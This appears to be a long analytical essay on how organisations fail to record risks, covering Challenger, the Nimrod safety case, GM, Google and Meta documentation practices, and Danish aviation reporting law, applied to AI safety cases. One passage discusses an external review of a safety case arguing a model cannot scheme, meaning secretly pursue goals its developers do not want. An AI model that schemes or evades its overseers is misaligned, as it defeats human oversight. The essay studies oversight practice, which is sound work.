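After the accident, an appendix to a National Academies report proposed that NASA state the risk of losing a shuttle as a curve, whose width would show how uncertain the estimate was. A wide curve would address the objection about false precision. NASA later used probabilities to choose between designs. *Risk and Reliability*, a chapter from NASA's planning for Moon and Mars missions, favours a rocket built around a single solid booster partly because it had the lowest probability of losing the crew.

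NASA also changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the people controlling the launch. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again blamed barriers that stifled disagreement.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the cause of the accident was "mistake, not misconduct". She began studying it because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But actions she had taken for violations turned out to follow NASA's rules, she told Times Higher Education. Her conclusion is at odds with the idea that people hid a danger to protect themselves. Hiding it would count as "amoral" calculation, a term that *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) uses for calculations so tainted by self-interest,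 economics or politics that they lead to intentional wrongdoing or harm.

She called the process the normalization of deviance. When a flight came back with damaged seals, engineers and managers formally acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. They compared the next damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage, so the standard dropped a little each time without anyone deciding to lower it.

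This explains the omission of the seal problem from the official record better than fear of blame does. The commission found no mention of it in several inches of paper certifying Challenger as ready, including two certificates that Kilminster had signed that month. Aldrich discovered that the booster project had not classed seal erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had to log it. The commission thought the managers responsible had not believed the risk was critical. Even Boisjoly had accepted flights in warmer weather, and one of the charts he showed that evening set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

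Vaughan's account explains the evening itself less well. Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald did not see a launch at 26°F as normal, and the executives' silence when Mason asked who wanted to fly suggests that they had doubts too. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, Allinson accuses her of reducing the launch decision to routine business carried out by cogs in a machine. The criticism has some merit, since Lund and Kilminster had each advised against the launch before they voted for it.

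Comparing private and written estimates would also fail to detect normalization, because a manager who had come to see eroded seals as ordinary would give the same low figure in both. OpenAI's on-call staff may have been in a similar position in June 2026.

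## The Nimrod safety case: approval without adequate reading

The people who approved a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had not properly read the work they were approving. Joseph Kilminster, by contrast, knew the engineers' objections when he signed the page recommending Challenger's launch about twenty years earlier.

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 refueled in midair over Afghanistan. Within minutes, leaked fuel ignited on a hot-air pipe. The crew could not reach the fire, and no automatic system protected that part of the fuselage (Haddon-Cave, 2017). All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

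### Author, adviser and approver

British regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, to find and deal with catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Ministry of Defence guidance also justifies them on the grounds that courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony. An organisation that fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to produce a document, but not necessarily to think hard about its contents.

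The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes three organisations' parts in the work:

| Role | Organisation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Author | BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Find and assess the hazards (phases 1 and 2) |
| Adviser | QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice |
| Approver | Nimrod Integrated Project Team, part of the Ministry of Defence | Accept BAE's work and deal with the remaining hazards (phase 3) |

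The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The safety case began with a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the aircraft had changed. Its makers fitted the hot air pipe in about 1969, connected it to an extra cooling system in about 1979, and permanently installed equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. All three design decisions contributed to the fire. When BAE started work in 2001, the full combination had been flying for only about 12 years. If that combination had a 2% chance each year of destroying an aircraft (an invented figure), there would be a 78% chance of 12 years without a loss.

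BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning they needed more work, and 30% "unclassified", meaning they had no risk category. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* gives the second figure as "over 30%". The two groups overlap, and H73, the hazard involved in the fire, was in both.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave QinetiQ and the project team the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ had sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and Haddon-Cave criticised the company for asking no intelligent questions. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, with too little supervision.

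BAE seems to have disclosed more in its written reports than in its presentation, since a careful reader could have found the gaps in them. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ gave its approval without reading any of them. The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". In November 2004, before the work was complete, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

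Each organisation could assume that another was doing the checking. BAE had a customer and an adviser to catch its mistakes, the project team had hired experts, and QinetiQ had never clarified its own role. This diffusion of responsibility can make extra approvals worthless. If each checker misses a serious error 30% of the time, three who check independently will all miss it 2.7% of the time. But if the second and third approve the work because the first seemed satisfied, the error will get through 30% of the time, even though the document still carries three approvals.

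### What the safety case stated about the fire hazard

The pipe ran through a compartment beside a fuel tank. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, compares what the safety case stated about this area with the facts:

| Safety case | Facts |
|---|---|
| Fuel leaks were "improbable", with a coupling leaking once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |
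| The hot pipe was in use only when the engines started | It was in use routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire | The compartment had no such equipment |

The safety case attributed its estimate of one leak per million hours to "in-service data", but the real data contradicted it. Even if all 38 Nimrods that entered service had flown day and night, that rate would have meant one leak every three years, and the actual rate was one a fortnight. If the estimate applied to a whole aircraft, it was therefore too low by a factor of at least 78. The gap is smaller if it applied to each coupling, since an aircraft has many, but the Military Aviation Authority calls the estimate "far too optimistic".

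A correct entry would have started with the maintenance records, which indicated about 26 leaks a year. The author would then have had to estimate how often leaking fuel would reach the pipe and ignite. Nobody had good data on that, so an honest estimate would have been a wide range. If one leak in 1,000 caused a fire, the fleet's risk of a fire would be 2.6% a year. With the safety case's leak rate, the same calculation gives about 0.03%, even assuming the aircraft flew constantly.

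The entry would also have needed to cover fuel that overflowed during refuelling, which Haddon-Cave considered a more likely source than a leaking coupling, and the most likely overall. Earlier flights had shown that a valve just in front of the compartment could expel fuel, which could then run back along the fuselage and seep into the compartment. Because a hot pipe was in constant use and there was no way to put out a fire, the author could have called the risk intolerable without a precise probability.

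At the inquest, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, admitted that the team's risk grading was wrong. The journalist Elizabeth Clifford-Marsh reported his evidence that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable" and that a higher grade would have warranted further action. A BBC report, copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004.

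### Carelessness, pressure or fear of owning a finding

Carelessness, encouraged by the belief that the aircraft was safe, explains most of the failure. Nobody had much to gain by claiming fire equipment that did not exist, and one conversation with a Nimrod crew would have corrected the claim about the pipe. Operators at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, did not know that the original safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. The Military Aviation Authority was explaining a fire, so it chose errors that had hidden the danger of one. The fact that all the errors in the table made the aircraft look safer is therefore weak evidence of a motive.

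Pressure made carelessness more likely. BAE rushed its work and cut corners. On the government side, the Review's thirteenth chapter (reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*) describes a goal of cutting the military logistics organisation's output costs by 20%. A former senior officer recalled that by 2004 people who wanted promotion had to be "on top of your budget", whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness. Haddon-Cave concluded that the cuts and reorganisations had distracted Baber and a colleague, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, from the safety case. He thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them. Career ambition alone would have led an officer in their position to spend his time on savings, but that is a different motive from wanting to keep a danger out of the record.

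BAE's conduct at the handover is the best evidence for accountability aversion. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reported Haddon-Cave's findings that one BAE manager had not disclosed large gaps in the analysis and that another was prepared to let the customer receive a "deliberately misleading impression" of how complete the work was. Hiding the gaps protected the managers from criticism, but it also let the company finish a job for a customer. The summary of the Review doesn't separate the two motives.

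They hid unfinished work, which fits accountability aversion only loosely. BAE had not properly assessed H73, so it had no estimate of the fire risk to leave out or soften. The project team did grade the risk, and it had a reason to prefer a low grade because a higher one would have meant more work. Baber called the grading a mistake. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but there is no sign that anyone on the team privately thought the risk was higher.

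QinetiQ's approval is evidence that fear of blame was not the motive, because someone who expected to defend a signature at an inquiry would at least have opened the reports first. Allan McDonald thought about a board of inquiry the night before Challenger's launch, and he refused to sign. More personal exposure to blame might have improved the Nimrod safety case, if people had felt it before the accident.

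Haddon-Cave was inconsistent about how much the people involved had cared. He rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and attributed the problems to structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. But he also called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

### The ten people named

The government had told Haddon-Cave to assess where responsibility lay, and he criticised ten people by name: three at BAE, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two senior officers who had run defence logistics during the cuts. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, contrasts this with civil accident investigations under international rules, which aim to prevent accidents and do not apportion blame. Haddon-Cave wrote that he had named people only where this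 was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest".

For Pennington, the names removed any doubt about the Review's independence, which was open to question because it sat in ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that the report disregarded evidence of earlier systemic failures. If so, some of the ten took the blame for weaknesses they had inherited. BAE said the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave had described BAE as "a company in denial", according to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

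Witnesses and engineers may become less candid if they expect a report to name them. Haddon-Cave evidently cared about candour, since he recommended a "reporting culture" and a "just culture", in which people can admit honest mistakes without punishment. Naming people is compatible with those recommendations if readers notice what he criticised. He faulted most of the eight people who worked on the safety case for failing to check, supervise or disclose, which is closer to process accountability than to outcome accountability. An adviser who had read the reports and written "we cannot yet say how likely this fire is" would have met his standard. But an engineer who saw only the headlines might conclude that it was safest to sign nothing.

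The government created the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator after the Review. DE&S, the ministry's equipment and support organisation, counts this among the Review's most significant results. The authority's rules make identifiable "duty holders" accountable for the risk to life from flying an aircraft, and require them to use a safety case to show how they manage that risk. Duty holders are senior officers in charge of flying, so responsibility now falls on people who know how crews use the aircraft. Each new programme also has a single "senior responsible owner".

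After these changes, the authority's own audits found that people still poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case. It reported that the document was too often a store of evidence with no argument connecting it. Haddon-Cave had also recommended the name "risk case", because authors tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be, but the authority's manual still uses "safety case". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the principles Haddon-Cave proposed for such documents, including that they be succinct, accessible and "home-grown".

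### Stating confidence in an AI safety case

AI developers, including OpenAI in 2026, are adopting safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which reconsiders how to build them for advanced AI, cites the Nimrod Review. A signature on a safety case proves that someone approved it, but not that anyone, including the signer, believes its claims about the risk. To find out what approvers believe, a company could ask each of them, before the signing and without the document at hand, which hazard worries them most and what evidence would change their mind.

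Another approach is to make the authors state how confident they are in each part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of a safety case arguing that an AI model was not capable enough to add to the danger of cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence and has people search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt any part of it. Each basic component gets a probability of being sound. There are two ways to combine the probabilities:

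- The product method multiplies them, which assumes that the components are independent.
- The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a cautious figure that holds even if the components are not independent.

The part they tested had seven components. If the authors are 90% confident in each, their overall confidence is 48% by the first method and 30% by the second. To reach 95% overall, they need about 99.3% confidence in every component by either method. With 70 components, they would need about 99.93% in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that authors could justify such high confidence, particularly in claims about the future.

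The requirement is so strict because every component has to hold. It would be less strict if several different arguments supported the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, there is only a 4% chance that both are wrong. The Nimrod approvals are a warning against assuming independence, because the three organisations appeared to provide separate checks but did not.

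An author's confidence in a safety argument is also different from the risk itself. If the author is 95% confident that a model poses no unacceptable risk, the other 5% is the chance that the argument fails. A model can be safe even when the argument for it is bad, so an executive who reads "95%" as a 5% chance of catastrophe has misunderstood it. To state the risk, the author would have to put it in the claim, for example by arguing that the chance of a specified amount of damage is below 1%.

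The initial probabilities still need a source. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with language models so that outsiders could repeat the process. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and the process doesn't require any person to believe it. An approver could accept the number much as the Nimrod team accepted its contractor's work. The researchers found it very hard to get credible numbers, and thought the main benefit of trying was that it improved the safety case.

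They also advise showing confidence to executives in pictures rather than text where possible. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whose article Haddon-Cave recommended as compulsory reading, had warned that complex coloured diagrams can dazzle people and make them overconfident. A diagram would be useful if it showed which claims nobody has checked, but it can just as easily hide them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an idea of how much work adequate reading takes. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers do not want. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Each reviewer first read it alone and noted concerns, so that nobody could just adopt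 a colleague's opinion. The team then checked the logic, wrote structured arguments against the safety case, called "counter-cases", and developed the three most promising.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Reviewers in that position can find a gap in the reasoning, as QinetiQ could have done by reading BAE's reports. They would have more trouble detecting a false statement of fact. Someone had to look inside the Nimrod, or ask the people who maintained it, to discover that its fire equipment did not exist. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contained a similar error, since it relied on biological weapons filters that were switched off for the company's contractors.

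## General Motors, Google and Meta: company advice on what employees should not write

Courts, investigators and former employees have made public some of the advice that staff at General Motors (GM), Google and Meta received about what not to write. With this advice, readers have less need to guess whether someone kept a danger out of the record on purpose than in most of the cases so far.

Of the three companies' cases, GM's is the closest to a safety review. In several of its cars from the 2003 model year on, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition from "run" to "accessory". That cut the engine, power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production, but the company did not recall the cars until February 2014. By that June it had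 linked the defect to 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents.

### Meetings without notes

Some GM employees told investigators that they took no notes at critical safety meetings "because they believed GM lawyers did not want notes taken", according to a passage quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The investigators found no order banning notes, so the employees may have been following a rule that did not exist.

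Two former GM officials said that company lawyers audited some employees' emails every year for material that opponents could use in court, according to Vlasic's *GM lawyers hid fatal flaw, from critics and one another*. The audits were part of a wider programme to reduce stored data, and such programmes are common in large companies.

The missing notes made it hard for Valukas to establish why GM had closed an investigation of the Cobalt's stalls in 2005. He told a U.S. House hearing in June 2014 that there were no notes, and that everyone at the meeting said someone else was responsible for closing the investigation. Whatever the reason for the lack of notes, it protected the people who made the decision and would have left anyone who objected unable to prove it.

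The switch passed through so many GM committees that Valukas called the identity of any actual decision-maker "impenetrable". Mary Barra, the chief executive, described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. The legal scholar W. Bradley Wendel wrote in Jotwell that GM had created the committees to catch defects, but that because several handled parts of the same problem, nobody had to make sure that anything got done.

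### The words that GM discouraged

In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a message about the ignition switch. According to Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, it mentioned the potential for a "stall" and advised customers to take unneeded items off their key chains. In December GM sent dealers a fuller bulletin that did not use the word "stall". CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reported that GM had left it out because it was a "hot" word.

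Steven Oakley, who drafted the December bulletin, also told the investigators that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he thought his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. This is the best evidence of accountability aversion at GM, because the same person softened a safety record and feared for his job. But he gave the two statements separately, and he may have dropped the word only because GM's bulletins did not normally use it.

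By January 2008 GM was teaching engineers which words to avoid. The training slides became public as an attachment to the *Consent Order* (2014) between GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. One slide lists almost 70 "judgment words". Many are lurid, such as "rolling sarcophagus", "Kevorkianesque" and "widow-maker". But the list also includes words that engineers could hardly avoid when reporting a safety problem, such as "safety", "serious", "dangerous", "defect" and "problem".

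Another slide suggests replacements:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |

The replacement for "failed" is an improvement, because a measurement is more useful to another engineer. The replacement for "safety" is less informative than the original, because it changes a statement that something is a safety matter into a statement that it might be one.

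GM had also reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars, and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language. It gave "This is a safety and security issue" as an example of an unhelpful comment. Its example of a helpful one described windshield wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. An engineer repairing the wipers would prefer the second comment, but someone deciding which of a hundred complaints to investigate first would want both kinds.

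GM's slides were inconsistent about whether engineers could give their own judgment. One allowed "engineering results, facts, and judgments" but ruled out speculation and opinion, while another required writing to rest only on fact. GM showed its staff how to describe a crack in millimetres, but not how to state the chance that it would hurt someone. An estimate that a defect has a 3% chance of killing someone is a judgment about the future, which a cautious engineer could easily have taken for speculation.

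Engineers could have described the risk with simple arithmetic, without using the word "dangerous". As a made-up example, suppose that 1 in 2,000 cars stalls at speed each year and that 1 in 500 of those stalls causes a serious crash. A fleet of two million cars would then have 1,000 stalls and two serious crashes a year.

### An email about an Impala

An email from October 2005 contains language that employees following the 2008 advice would have left out. A GM employee was driving a 2006 Chevrolet Impala at 45 miles per hour when it hit a pothole and shut off, and the car behind had to swerve around her. "I think this is a serious safety problem," she wrote, adding that she was "thinking big recall". She recommended a switch that was harder to turn.

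A member of Congress read the email aloud at the June 2014 hearing. GM had announced the Impala's recall two days earlier, almost nine years after she wrote the email.

Under the 2008 guidelines, she could have kept the speed, the pothole and the recommendation. She would have had to replace the words "serious", "safety" and "problem", and her prediction of a recall would have looked like speculation. Her manager would still have known what the car did, but not that an employee thought it needed a recall. Her plain warning did not lead to a quick recall, though, so freer language alone would not have been enough.

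### Whether the advice delayed the recall

Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, attributes the delayed recall partly to a technical misunderstanding. The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail when the key turned to "accessory". They regarded a stall as an inconvenience for customers, so they argued about whether a repair was worth its cost. Valukas puts more weight on this misunderstanding than on missing notes or forbidden words, and did not prove that the notes or words delayed the recall.

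The 2008 slides came too late to have caused that mistake. Some of the material may be older, since one slide lists a headline about recalls in 2003 as a current event, but there is no evidence that it influenced the engineers who closed the first investigation. When Valukas discussed the word "stall" before the House, he said only that GM's sensitivity "might have created" the impression that staff should avoid words that prompt hard questions.

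Some argue that language mattered more. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a Washington Post article which argued that GM's clichés created labels that discouraged critical thinking. "Customer convenience" is a plausible example, because a committee that sees this label has no reason to ask about airbags. But the engineers chose the label because they had misunderstood the car, so it could have prolonged the mistake without having caused it.

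An unchanged part number did more demonstrable harm. Raymond DeGiorgio, a GM engineer, had approved the original switch even though it turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. In 2006 he approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Investigators saw that later cars had far fewer airbag failures, but they believed that all the cars had the same switch. They asked DeGiorgio whether anything had changed, and he said no. In 2013 an expert working for a crash victim's family discovered the change by taking two switches apart and comparing them.

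DeGiorgio may have had a motive for leaving the change out of the record, since a new part number would have drawn attention to his earlier approval. He told Valukas that he should have changed the number but could not recall why he hadn't. Whatever his reason, GM's rules required a new number, so he went against the company's advice on documentation.

GM also overlooked written warnings. A Wisconsin state trooper had identified the switch as the likely cause of a fatal crash, and GM had his report on its computers by February 2007. According to Vlasic, nobody at the company read it for seven years. As with the Nimrod safety case, writing down the finding did not help people who did not read it.

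### What critics said about the Valukas report

Valukas found no cover-up, which he defined as someone knowing that something was a safety issue and taking steps to conceal it. The chairman of the House hearing found it hard to believe that none of GM's 210,000 employees had said the company was making a mistake. When Valukas described how GM had been accumulating evidence of deaths, failed airbags and a link to the switch, another member said this "smacks of a big cover-up".

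The definition of a cover-up is hard to meet in a company where people avoided taking notes and hesitated to write "safety". The documents will probably contain little proof that anyone knew of a safety issue, even if someone did. Valukas also relied on interviews, but witnesses had an interest in saying that they had misunderstood the danger, and he had no access to witnesses from Delphi, the company that made the switch. His finding therefore shows only that he lacked evidence of a cover-up.

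The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, went further and accused him of writing a defence against criminal charges. It pointed out that GM had recalled two other models in May 2004 because their engines stalled, after GM's own committees had classed that fault as a safety defect. The regulator had shown GM a survey in which all 76 owners called stalling a safety hazard. The group also counted 300 recalls by other manufacturers for stalling.

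This is strong evidence that people at GM knew stalling could be dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the Cobalt's engineers knew, because they may not have heard of the other recall or may have thought that drivers could steer a stalled Cobalt to the side of the road. The 2004 recall also followed a long dispute with the regulator, so it does not show that GM's staff agreed with the decision.

In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to resolve federal criminal charges that it had concealed the defect from the regulator and misled customers. Prosecutors charged no individual employees, but 15 people lost their jobs after the Valukas report, so dismissal was the more realistic danger. At the June 2014 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette said a source close to GM had told her that the dismissals had only made staff more afraid of losing their jobs.

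The lawyers' role is also disputed. By 2011 an outside law firm had warned GM that it might owe punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem for so many years. If, as Stephen Casper argues, evidence that a company knew of a problem pushes it to act, GM should have responded quickly, but the recall took about three more years. One reason may be that the warning stayed among lawyers. GM's general counsel did not learn of the deaths until February 2014, although his staff had settled five fatal cases, including one for $5 million, the most they could pay without asking him.

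ACC Docket, a journal for companies' in-house lawyers, asked whether it was fair to blame GM's lawyers for missing the pattern. Wendel thought the lawyers had confused defending the company in court with advising it on what to do. Lawyers need candid notes to advise a company, though they have reason to dislike such notes when defending a case.

The warnings also stayed protected from outsiders. In 2015 a federal judge refused to give people suing GM the company's communications with its lawyers, according to The Truth About Cars' *Judge* (2015). In a letter now on file with the regulator, General Motors asks outside lawyers to take any potential safety issue promptly to senior company lawyers, including the general counsel.

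In the 2014 agreement, GM paid $35 million, the maximum civil penalty for reporting the defect late. NHTSA (2014) criticised the company for discouraging employees from using essential words such as "defect" and "dangerous". GM did not have to withdraw all of its writing advice, but it promised to improve training on documentation, encourage discussion of defects and disavow "certain statements" on the slides. That promise has no end date, although most of the agreement expired after three years.

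### Google's deleted chats

Google gave employees a training course called "Communicate with Care". The US Justice Department sued the company in 2020 for illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search. It said Google had told employees to avoid words such as "crush", "kill" and "block" when they wrote about competitors. It later accused Google of teaching employees to add a lawyer to sensitive business emails and ask for advice, so that the company could claim legal privilege. The department said the lawyer never replied in many of these emails.

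Google's internal chat system also deleted many messages after 24 hours unless someone turned on chat history. When lawsuits required the company to preserve evidence, it left employees to decide which chats to save. In 2023 it stopped automatic deletion for employees whose messages it had to preserve. Google said it took its legal obligations seriously and had handed over millions of documents.

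Three federal judges examined these practices in separate cases:

| Case | What the judge found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| App store, brought by Epic Games and others (James Donato, 2023) | Google failed to preserve chats and intended to keep them out of the lawsuit | Google had to pay the other side's legal costs on this issue, and jurors could assume that the lost chats would have hurt it |
| Search (Amit Mehta, 2024) | He was "taken aback by the lengths" to which Google went to avoid a paper trail | None, with a warning that Google might not be so lucky next time |
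| Advertising technology (Leonie Brinkema, 2025) | Google's disregard for the rules on evidence and misuse of legal privilege "may well be sanctionable" | None at that stage, because other evidence already proved the case |

Google lost all three cases. Because the government won the last two on the evidence that survived, the judges did not need to decide what the missing messages would have proved. A company that deletes enough messages to win its case might face no penalty if nobody can show what it deleted.

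The cases were about competition, where the company and the people it might harm are on opposite sides. If Google's executives avoided writing "crush", their colleagues lost little they needed to know, because an executive who uses that word is boasting about a rival. An engineer who writes "dangerous", however, is often asking a colleague for help.

### Meta's research on young users

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research into harm to children using its virtual reality headsets. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given documents to Congress. The group said Meta tightened its control of sensitive research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers in 2021.

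The group said that Meta told researchers they could reduce the legal risk by involving lawyers, so that privilege would protect the work, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal". Sattizahn also said that a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview recording in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality.

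Meta replied that its critics had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved almost 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. That is reasonable evidence against the claim that Meta stopped doing such research, but not against the claim about wording, because a company can approve a study and then have lawyers edit the results.

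A court ruling the next month, October 2025, gave the allegations some support. The District of Columbia had sued Meta over harm to young users of its social networks, and wanted communications that Meta said were privileged. Privilege does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud, and Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court applied that exception. She found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability.

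Meta disagreed with the ruling. It described the exchanges as routine discussions between lawyers and their client, and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. Williams was deciding which documents the District could use, which requires less proof than finding that Meta had broken the law.

If the former employees are right, the leak made later records less candid. Meta's researchers had written frank reports, and after some became public in 2021, the company responded by changing how researchers wrote.

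### Advice to be accurate and advice to leave no trace

Companies have good reasons to tell employees to write carefully. GM warned in its slides that a lawyer could quote a casual phrase out of context and make it seem worse than the author meant. The mock jurors described in section 1 punished companies for having weighed risks against costs, which suggests that this fear is reasonable. Precise language also helps safety, because an engineer can't tell from a phrase like "rolling sarcophagus" what needs repair. GM also told staff to make sure that someone dealt with any risk they identified.

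One way to test whether a company's advice is only about accuracy or is meant to hide things is to rewrite a true warning as the company recommends, then have a colleague who was not involved read it a year later. If the advice is only about accuracy, the colleague should still be able to tell what happened, how serious the writer thought it was and who decided what to do.

| Advice or practice | What happened? | The writer's view? | Who decided? |
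|---|---|---|---|
| GM: give the size of a crack | Yes, in more detail | Partly | Yes |
| GM: "has potential safety implications" | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| GM: no notes at safety meetings | No | No | No |
| Google: avoid "crush" and "kill" | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Google: delete chats after a day | No | No | No |
| Google: copy in a lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta: describe findings vaguely (alleged) | Partly | No | Yes |
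| Meta: block or remove findings (disputed) | No | No | No |

Copying in a lawyer passes because people inside the company can still read the email, even though judges criticised Google for misusing privilege. The practice can harm a plaintiff, since the court may not be able to read the email. It could also make an AI reviewer more willing to write "3%", but only if the reviewer trusts the protection, and the Meta ruling shows that a court can remove that protection later.

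The test also misses bias. Advice might discourage alarming words and allow reassuring ones, which would make the overall record too reassuring even if each document were accurate. GM's list includes "dangerous" but not "safe". To check for this bias, a company could ask its reviewers to apply the same rules to "we are sure this model is dangerous" and "we are sure this model is safe". If they change only the first, the rules are doing more than improving accuracy.

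### AI developers' internal documents

Google and Meta both develop advanced AI models, so the staff who review those models work for companies with a history of advising employees on what not to write. But the lawsuits concerned other parts of their businesses and do not show what AI safety staff learned in training. As of December 2026, no known public document shows a frontier AI developer telling its reviewers to avoid certain words, take no notes or leave out estimates of risk.

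Lawsuits have produced other internal documents from AI developers, and some are very frank. The employees who wrote them had not learned to avoid leaving a record. In early 2025 a court unsealed messages from Meta employees who had downloaded pirated books to train the company's AI models. One engineer had written that doing this from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". The messages unsealed in the publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft were similarly frank, as were the employee warnings that California quoted in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

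Of these examples, only the warnings in California's lawsuit concerned safety. The examples prove that some employees write candidly, but they don't show how many do, because lawyers choose the most damaging documents to quote. A frank message is therefore much more likely to become public than a cautious one, and an unrecorded conversation cannot become public.

At least one AI executive is known to have tried to leave less of a written record. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent independent board members a 52-page memo criticising Sam Altman, the chief executive. He testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that he had used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He was acting on his own initiative, and the memo was about Altman's conduct, not the risk of a model. He gave his detailed criticism to people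 who could act on it and tried to limit who else would read it, but the memo still became evidence in a lawsuit.

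## Laws that protect or expose the person who records a risk

Companies discourage written warnings partly because courts can use them, so a change in the law should change what people write. Danish aviation is a good test of this because its rules on safety reports changed twice within a few years.

### Denmark's two changes

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of its safety reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to a presentation by Christensen (2007), one of the authority's directors, in *Learning from Incidents*.

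Air traffic controllers were also keeping quiet. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that they feared sanctions if they reported a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, particularly if they were partly at fault. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on national television. Parliament voted unanimously to change the law the next year, and the new system began in August 2001. It has four main rules:

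- Controllers, pilots and aircraft mechanics must report incidents, and face a fine if they do not.
- Anyone who reports within 72 hours has immunity from prosecution and discipline over the incident, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- The agency that handles the reports must keep the reporter's name and the contents confidential, and a breach is itself an offence.
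- An employer may still retrain a controller or take one off duty for lack of skill, but not as a punishment.

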